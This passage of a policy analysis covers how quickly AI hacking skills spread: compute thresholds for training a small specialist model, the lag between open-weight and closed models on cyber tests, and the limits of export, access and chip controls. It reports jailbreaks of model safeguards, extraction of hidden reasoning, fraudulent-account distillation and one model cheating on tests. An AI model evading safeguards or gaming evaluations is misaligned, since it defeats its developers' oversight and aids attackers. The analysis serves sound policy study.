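For the added part, the training times give an upper limit. Normann and colleagues recorded 6,007 seconds of imitation and 41,579 seconds of practice, each on four H100 chips. That makes 190,342 chip-seconds, or about 53 chip-hours. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, the rate implied by Barnett's 2025 comparison of chips. The most that the chips could have done in that time is therefore:

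190,342 × 10^15 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations

The true number is probably several times lower, because chips seldom run at full speed. This can be checked for the imitation stage, where the model read 2,000 records of about 8,750 tokens each ten times over, or 175 million tokens in total. That takes about 4 × 10^18 operations by the six-operations rule, roughly a sixth of what the chips could have performed in the time.

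The upper limit leaves out the teacher's work, which the EU would count towards the 10^25 test. At half a byte per parameter, the teacher's 160 gigabytes can hold at most about 320 billion parameters. Running a model takes around two operations per parameter for each token. Even if the teacher used every parameter for every token, writing the 2,000 records and another 200 for checking would have taken about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. Discarded attempts would add to this, but the teacher's work would match the upper limit for the training itself only if they contained about 15 times as many tokens as the records kept.

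The abandoned experiments were larger. Training with each of the four rewards for the full 1,000 steps would have taken at most 2.2 × 10^21 operations if every step took as long as in the final run.

| Stage | Operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of Qwen3 4B | 8.6 × 10^23 | about 1/12 | about 1/120 |
| Final imitation and practice | at most 1.9 × 10^20 | at most 1/50,000 | at most 1/500,000 |
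| All four reward experiments | at most 2.2 × 10^21 | at most 1/4,500 | at most 1/45,000 |

Specialisation added at most 0.02% to the computation already used to train the model. The EU's threshold for a significant modification is a third of the original training computation, in this case 2.9 × 10^23 operations. The Vienna group could have repeated its final run about 1,500 times before reaching that threshold, or about 175 times under the Commission's lower fallback figure.

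Even if the estimate for specialisation were ten times too low, the corrected figure would still be far below every legal threshold. Starting with a larger model would also make little difference. Giving a 40-billion-parameter model the same amount of training would take about ten times as many operations, or 1.9 × 10^21. But if that model had learned from the same text, its pretraining would also have taken ten times as many operations, so the threshold in the modification test would be ten times higher too.

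The Vienna group trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original model and leaves it unchanged. Normann and colleagues point out that a developer can train a separate adapter for each task and run them all with one copy of the original. Training fifty such adapters would take less than 10^22 operations in total, about a thousandth of the EU's threshold.

### What a lower threshold would catch

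A regulator could bring Qwen3 4B within the rules by lowering the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to, say, 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer would then have to test the model before release. But if training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with about 2.9 × 10^23 operations, which is below the new threshold.

Testing the original model might also miss the danger. Before the extra training, it did worse on the Vienna test than several models that anyone can download. An accurate report of that result would have given little idea of what the training could add. To find out, the developer would have had to train the model for hacking as part of the test.

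To cover the specialisation itself, the threshold would have to be no higher than 1.9 × 10^20 operations, the upper limit for the Vienna runs. Because that figure is an upper limit, even a threshold set exactly there would probably miss the specialisation. University courses and small businesses train models on that scale. Barnett (2025) estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10^19 operations, about a fifth of the Vienna limit.

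A regulator could count only the operations used to train an existing model further, but couldn't tell from that count what the training was for. The same 53 chip-hours could teach a model to answer customers' questions or sort medical records. A government that kept lowering the threshold would learn more about the models used as starting points for specialized training, but almost nothing about which of them someone had then trained to attack computers.

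## How quickly frontier skills reach open-weight and small models

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. In cybersecurity, most measurements of the lag from 2026 are between 4 and 7 months. Small models take longer, but nobody appears to have measured how much longer for hacking. On general tests in 2025, small models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

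Access controls can keep a skill scarce only for as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. A government that discovers a danger by testing the largest closed models also has about that long to act before anyone can download a model with the same skill.

### Finding the earliest match

Researchers measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as an open-weight model on a test, then counting the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights became public on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

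The lag between closed and open-weight models grows by a day every day until a new open-weight model shortens it, so measurements made on release days show it at its shortest. These measurements also cover only gaps that have already closed. The best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to reach that score.

The gap can look longer when measured in points. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that leading open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of 4 months, or 8 points, on its own general index. The best closed models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace 8 points would take about 7 months. One reason for the difference is that closed models improve in steps. Suppose an open-weight model scores 150, and successive closed models score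 148 and 153. The lag is counted from the release of the 153 model, which makes it shorter than if it were counted from when a smooth trend would have passed 150. If progress was unusually fast in early 2026, 8 points would also correspond to fewer months.

The general lag has changed little by this measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put it at 3 months, or 7 points.

### Measurements in cybersecurity

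In July 2026, AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. It used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. Of these, 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, 25 needed about one to three years of experience, 19 needed three to ten, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

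AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. The one it describes in most detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
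| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |

AISI's headline lag of 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was the best open-weight model it had tested. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also don't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

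The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Later that month, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release as an open-weight model. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes also ran ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to exploit known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the strongest closed models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

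These results show a large gap in skill but don't directly give a lag in months. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, a little over three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April. But the two best closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The lag on the same test can therefore be very different depending on whether it is measured to a first success or to equal reliability.

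### GLM-5.3 and the first of the 2026 jumps

The gap in exploit development soon narrowed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested it against Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model, and found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

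Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted that this skill would spread, so independent evidence matters here. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag for Epoch AI in October, using an index that combines scores from many security benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the main results:

| Model | Score on the cyber index | Month of release (2026) |
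|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 157 | March |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 160 | Announced in August |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 162 | April |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | 165 | April |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 171 | Later in the year |

Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Still, the index also places GLM-5.3 near the closed models of the spring. It scores 5 points below Mythos Preview and 11 below the leaders in October.

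GLM-5.3 also matters for compute thresholds. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". If so, Z.ai's models went from no full takeovers on Anthropic's second test to almost the level of Mythos Preview in about two months, without a new pretraining run. A regulator who looked only for such runs would then have missed the improvement.

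### Why the measurements disagree

The difference between AISI's 4 to 7 months and Epoch AI's 6 to 7 comes partly from the dates they used. AISI counted from one release to another, while Epoch AI counted back from October. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April, about 4 months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and about 6 months before Epoch AI published its figures on 16 October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also gave its model only to selected security partners at first. Anyone could download the weights by the end of September, so the lag to public release was between 4 and 6 months. Epoch AI's figures therefore don't show that the lag has widened since July.

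The choice of test makes a bigger difference. Kimi K3 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on CyberGym, which requires only a crash. But Kimi K3 never reached the top level on ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can take control of its target. Z.ai reports that its GLM-5.3 beat two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym. Judged by that result alone, open-weight models would have no lag.

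CyberGym no longer separates the best models well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) says that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague for a model to identify the right flaw, and that the strongest models have probably already earned nearly all the available points. Once several models are near a test's maximum score, a weaker model can match their scores while still being less skilled.

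Across 17 general benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions were public and 8 to 10 months where they were private. This may be because developers of open-weight models tune them to well-known benchmarks or fail to remove the questions from their training text. The gap may also reflect differences in the skills tested, since all the reasoning benchmarks were private. In addition, people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower an open-weight model's score.

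This pattern is a reason to doubt a short lag measured only on public tests. It doesn't explain why the lag is longer for hacking than on Epoch AI's general index, which also uses public tests. The cyber figures cover later months, include long attacks, and follow two closed models that improved unusually fast. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about 7 months for reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly.

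### Effort, cost and safeguards

A score also depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. AISI didn't tune its software for the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them. A low token limit could hide the advantage of the newest closed models, which benefit most from longer attempts. AISI checked this by rerunning its full set of 96 short tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times as many as before. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

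Testers also have to check how a model got its answers. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke the instructions in other tests. Scores from those tests would overstate its skill and make the lag between frontier and open-weight models look too short.

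Most comparisons give each model the same number of tokens, not the same budget. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, someone could make about 70 with DeepSeek. If a model had a 10% chance of success each time, 22 independent attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. On an undefended network, cheaper attempts can therefore make up for some of the lag, but they can't help with a step that the model never gets past.

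The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards before comparing them with Kimi K3, to measure skill. Ordinary customers can't switch those safeguards off. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. An attacker may therefore get more help from an open-weight model that is several months behind than from the best closed one.

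### Closed models that nobody outside has seen

The lag is normally counted from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores months before with private models. Even the release date of Mythos Preview is debatable, because Anthropic gave it to selected organisations and never to the public. Counting only public models would move the start to GPT-5.5, which came out a little over two weeks later.

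Mythos Preview also existed in two versions. According to Epoch AI, the early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Some published comparisons used the early version, which made the model look less exceptional than it was. If researchers assigned the April version's release date to the early version's scores, they would also misjudge how long an open-weight model took to match each version.

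The time a skill takes to spread should be counted from when outsiders could first use it, if the purpose is to judge how long access controls kept it scarce. The count should start earlier, when the developer's own tests first found the skill, if the purpose is to judge how much warning a government could have had. Only the developer knows how much earlier that was, unless it has to share its results.

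### What a few months mean in skill

How much a 4-month lag matters depends on how much models improve in that time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a way to convert the lag into a difference in capability. AISI estimated how long each of its short tasks would take a human expert, and timed experts on over a third of them. It then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

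In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. In November 2025, it had estimated 8 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, and METR's results for general software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

If *L* is the lag and *D* is the doubling time, both in months, a model that trails by *L* can handle tasks shorter by a factor of:

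2^(*L*/*D*)

With the length of tasks models can do doubling every 4.7 months, the best closed model can do tasks 1.8 times as long as an open-weight model that lags it by 4 months, and 2.8 times as long as one that lags by 7 months. If the best closed model could reliably do tasks that take an expert eight hours, an open-weight model would manage tasks that take roughly three to four and a half hours.

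| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 4.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter | 1.9 times shorter |
| 7 months | 1.8 times shorter | 2.8 times shorter | 3.2 times shorter |
| 12 months | 2.8 times shorter | 5.9 times shorter | 7.2 times shorter |

Under the same formula, it is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up in skill. If the doubling time has held steady at 4.7 months, the 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months meant that open-weight models could handle tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times shorter than frontier models could, and the gap in skill has narrowed since then. But if the doubling time in 2025 was closer to AISI's older estimate of 8 months, those tasks were only 1.7 to 2.4 times shorter, and the gap in skill has stayed the same or grown slightly even though the lag in months has fallen.

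### Why the jumps of 2026 make this rough

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress in 2026 was uneven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of Epoch's trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. AISI could no longer measure well how long a task the models could complete, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the low token limit.

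AISI has since built harder tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

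The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

GPT-5.6 Sol was among the leading models in August, so it took only a few months to go from complete failure to complete success. The underlying skill may not have jumped as sharply, because failures compound over a long attack. Raising the success rate at each of 32 steps from 93.3% to 99.5% would raise the chance of completing them all from about 11% to about 85%. "Two to three times shorter" is therefore a poor guide to which attacks an open-weight model can complete. Depending on the attack's difficulty, a lag of a few months could make the model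 slightly less reliable or leave it with no chance of success.

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Then, within 4 to 6 months, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. AISI hasn't published a result for any open-weight model on Zero Energy, so it's still unknown how long open-weight models will take to match the Astra models.

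### From large open-weight models to small ones

GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are far too large for a consumer graphics card. Researchers have done much less work on how long a skill takes to reach models that fit on one.

In the main measurement, from August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that could run on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 with the best closed models from earlier dates. It used four measures of general ability: hard science questions, questions across many academic subjects, a combined index, and a ranking based on which answers people preferred. The small models matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

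For example, the July 2025 update of Qwen3 30B answered 71% of the science questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 was the first closed model to exceed that score, reaching 75% in December 2024, so the lag was almost 8 months. On the combined index, Qwen3 30B scored 53, a level o3-mini had passed in January 2025, so the lag was 6 months.

Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. None of the four measures tested hacking. By late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models contained no newer figure for consumer hardware, and no one appears to have published an estimate of how far small models lag behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

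The data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate of the general lag allow a rough update. The hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B, a small model released in February 2026, scored 144.9. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released about 10 months earlier, in April 2025. Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model released a month before the Qwen model, scored 148.2. The first closed model to pass that score was GPT-5 in August 2025, 6 to 7 months before the Qwen release. On this comparison, the difference between the two lags puts the small model about 4 months behind a leading large one.

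The estimate is very uncertain because the 35-billion-parameter model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151. Its lag would be about 14 months at a score of 141 and about 3 months at 151. Still, the estimate suggests that the 2025 finding of a lag of 6 to 12 months was not badly out of date in early 2026.

On the hacking benchmark CyberGym, the best small specialist model was at least 7 months behind closed models. The specialist, a 27-billion-parameter model published in September 2026, scored 63.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 74% in February, and an earlier closed model may have passed 63.2% before that. The developers used different software, which could change the comparison somewhat. The best large open-weight models scored about the same as Mythos Preview, so they had almost caught up with closed models while small models were still far behind.

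If the 4-month gap between large and small models also applied to hacking, small models would reach a given level of skill 8 to 11 months after the first closed model. This is a guess that adds the gap from one general comparison to AISI's 4 to 7 months. It concerns overall hacking skill, and individual tasks may not follow it.

It may take much longer for small models to become able to carry out long attacks on unfamiliar systems, because these attacks require planning and broad knowledge. Large open-weight models are already further behind on the ranges than on short tasks, and AISI hasn't published range results for any small model. The delay may be much shorter for a narrow task that a program can generate and check, like the one the Vienna group chose. For such a task, the delay depends less on general progress than on how soon somebody decides to build the practice machines.

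## Whether limits on access to frontier models slow the spread

How soon a small specialist in a narrow task appears depends mostly on when somebody builds the practice machines and finds a teacher model. Limits on access to frontier models can delay this only if the builder needs a frontier model. The Vienna group didn't need one, because its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was an open-weight model that succeeded in 99.2% of attempts on the same test. Access limits can still delay the spread of harder skills that have no known public teacher yet, such as the attack on a well-protected network that OpenAI's Astra models completed.

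### How a frontier model can help build a specialist

The most direct help a frontier model can give is a set of worked examples for the small model to imitate. Access controls are best suited to limiting this kind of help, because the company hosting the frontier model sees every request for examples and can refuse it. But the builder may not need to make enough requests to stand out. The Vienna group kept 2,200 records of its teacher's work, which would have taken 44,000 requests at 20 per record. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. At that rate, about 66 accounts could have collected the Vienna records.

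The host would therefore have to recognise the requests by their content, which is difficult because attackers, hired testers and system administrators use many of the same commands. Normann and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many companies' models. The model took over their test machines in all 120 attempts, so its safeguards evidently didn't prevent this kind of work.

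Companies can also hide a model's reasoning and show customers only the result. This makes the records less useful, since the Vienna model learned much less from commands alone, though it still learned something. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated the company's models into revealing their hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases.

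A frontier model can also write the programs that generate practice machines. The host would see requests for scripts that set up a Linux system with a known weakness, which anyone teaching a security course might need. Blocking all such requests would inconvenience many honest users. Once the program works, the builder no longer needs the model. The program can produce any number of machines on the builder's own computer, even if the host withdraws access to the model.

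Automated grading gives a host even less control. The Vienna group's reward came from a short program that checked for a secret file, so grading didn't involve a model. If a hosted model had graded the attempts instead, its owner might have noticed 24,000 similar requests, because the final specialist was trained for 300 steps with 80 attempts in each. But people choose hacking for this kind of training largely because a program can check the result.

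### Eighteen days in June 2026

The US government's most drastic attempt to restrict a hosted model began three days after the model's release. Anthropic released the model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

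Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's central demand, that Anthropic obtain a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

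The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic, and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

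By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to test its most capable models and their safeguards.

The shutdown showed that a government can end the use of a hosted model worldwide within hours, which it can't do with an open-weight model. But the skill that had caused the alarm remained available. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. The directive covered neither. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, which concerns only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything that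 Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to maintain while other models offered comparable capabilities. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also obtained better safeguards and a promise of earlier testing before it lifted the controls, so the restriction may have served its purpose.

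### Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Members of the House of Representatives warned the department in a letter on 18 June that this precedent could affect developers, researchers and investors throughout the AI sector.

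It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt from someone abroad. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering prompts probably doesn't release it, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

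The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to do the same things. Harvard Law Review doubts this would succeed. The rules on release to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from one. If courts accepted the distillation argument, it would be hard to confine to frontier models, since answers from a much weaker model can also be useful for training.

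Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the directive in court on 23 June. The department withdrew the directive a week later, so the episode is little evidence that a similar order would survive in court.

### Access for vetted users

Vetted access is a less drastic control, where a company offers its most capable hacking model only to organisations it has checked, as with Mythos 5. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June a second American developer limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request.

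Vetting reduces the need to guess what each request is for. Anthropic can't tell whether a member of the public who asks Fable 5 to find a flaw wants to repair it or exploit it, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a precaution it calls a safety margin. It can allow more of these requests from a vetted hospital or power company. Limiting access to vetted organizations also leaves Anthropic far fewer accounts to watch for signs of large-scale copying.

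This protection weakens as the list of approved users grows. Each organisation adds employees who could misuse the model, passwords that someone could steal, and stored records of the model's work. A short list reduces these risks but leaves many defenders without the best tools. Axios reports that American allies' cyber capabilities weakened when they lost Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under the June directive.

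Vetting also withholds only what the public models can't or won't do. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the previous version of Opus solved every scenario in the Vienna test. Someone collecting records of Linux takeovers would therefore lose very little by being refused Mythos 5 and blocked by Fable 5, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped them.

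### Action against unauthorised distillation

American companies forbid competitors to use their models' answers as training data without permission, and since early 2026 they have accused several Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. Anthropic published its first figures in February. That same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a single campaign linked to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for three companies. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but the earlier bans hadn't ended the practice.

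The same month, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It describes a grey market of "transfer stations", services that pass on requests while hiding who sent them. Developers also spread their requests across several cloud companies and switch automatically when one blocks them. The agencies recommend that AI companies share information about suspicious activity, since each may see only a small part of a campaign.

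They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. This would be less effective against someone training a model to hack, who can run every recorded attack and discard those that fail, as the Vienna group did. An altered answer would get through only if the attack still worked, for instance because the company had changed only the explanation and not the commands.

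All these measures target companies that want to copy a model's general abilities, which takes an enormous number of answers. A small group that wants 2,000 examples of one skill is much harder to notice.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

The US agencies say distillation gives Chinese developers "significantly shorter" development times, and Anthropic says it lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time. Neither gives a figure in months. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the stronger model's answers. The Vienna experiments come close to such a comparison for one narrow skill. Imitating a teacher model nearly doubled the small model's success rate, but that teacher was free to download.

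The public evidence about particular models is also disputed. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some credited the model's technical innovations. The timing also limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed, because by 23 July, when Shen's article appeared, the public had been able to use it for less than four weeks in total. That is enough time for a late round of post-training, but hardly enough to build a whole model.

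The agencies repeated the accusation in September, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot. Some details in the agencies' advisory are puzzling. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used, although OpenAI had published its weights for anyone to download.

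The uneven abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be a sign that safeguards limit what a developer can copy from another company's model. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but much worse than American models at exploiting browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's classifiers had blocked answers about advanced hacking, so any data taken from Claude would have contained few of them. If so, Moonshot could have copied Claude's general skills but not its ability to exploit browser flaws.

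Z.ai's GLM-5.3 makes this explanation less reassuring. Within weeks of Kimi K3's test, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. According to the US agencies, Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026 and had also used Claude models. Its developers may have obtained hacking examples despite the safeguards, or they may have used distilled data for general skills and trained the model to hack through practice. In either case, blocking the answers delayed the spread of the skill by months at most.

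### Limits on chips and remote computing

Another way to slow the spread is to restrict the chips that foreign developers use to train large models. American rules already limited sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

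According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires an exporter to obtain a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

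The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

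The Vienna group used four. Even if the rule had applied to the group, its chips would have amounted to about 1/190 of the threshold. A company could also pretrain a small model from scratch without crossing it. With all 750 chips at full speed, training a model like Qwen3 4B would take:

(8.6 × 10^23) / (750 × 10^15) ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or 13 days

In practice, it might take a month. The rule could do more to slow the largest Chinese open-weight models, which need far more computing power and are the most likely future teachers. This affects small specialist models indirectly, by delaying the skills they could learn from those larger ones.

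### When an adequate teacher is already public

The Vienna group chose DeepSeek V4 Flash partly because its weights were public. The researchers used a hosted copy for convenience, but if the host had cut them off, they could have switched to another host or run the model themselves. The model takes up about 160 gigabytes, and the four H100s they rented for training have 320 gigabytes of memory in total.

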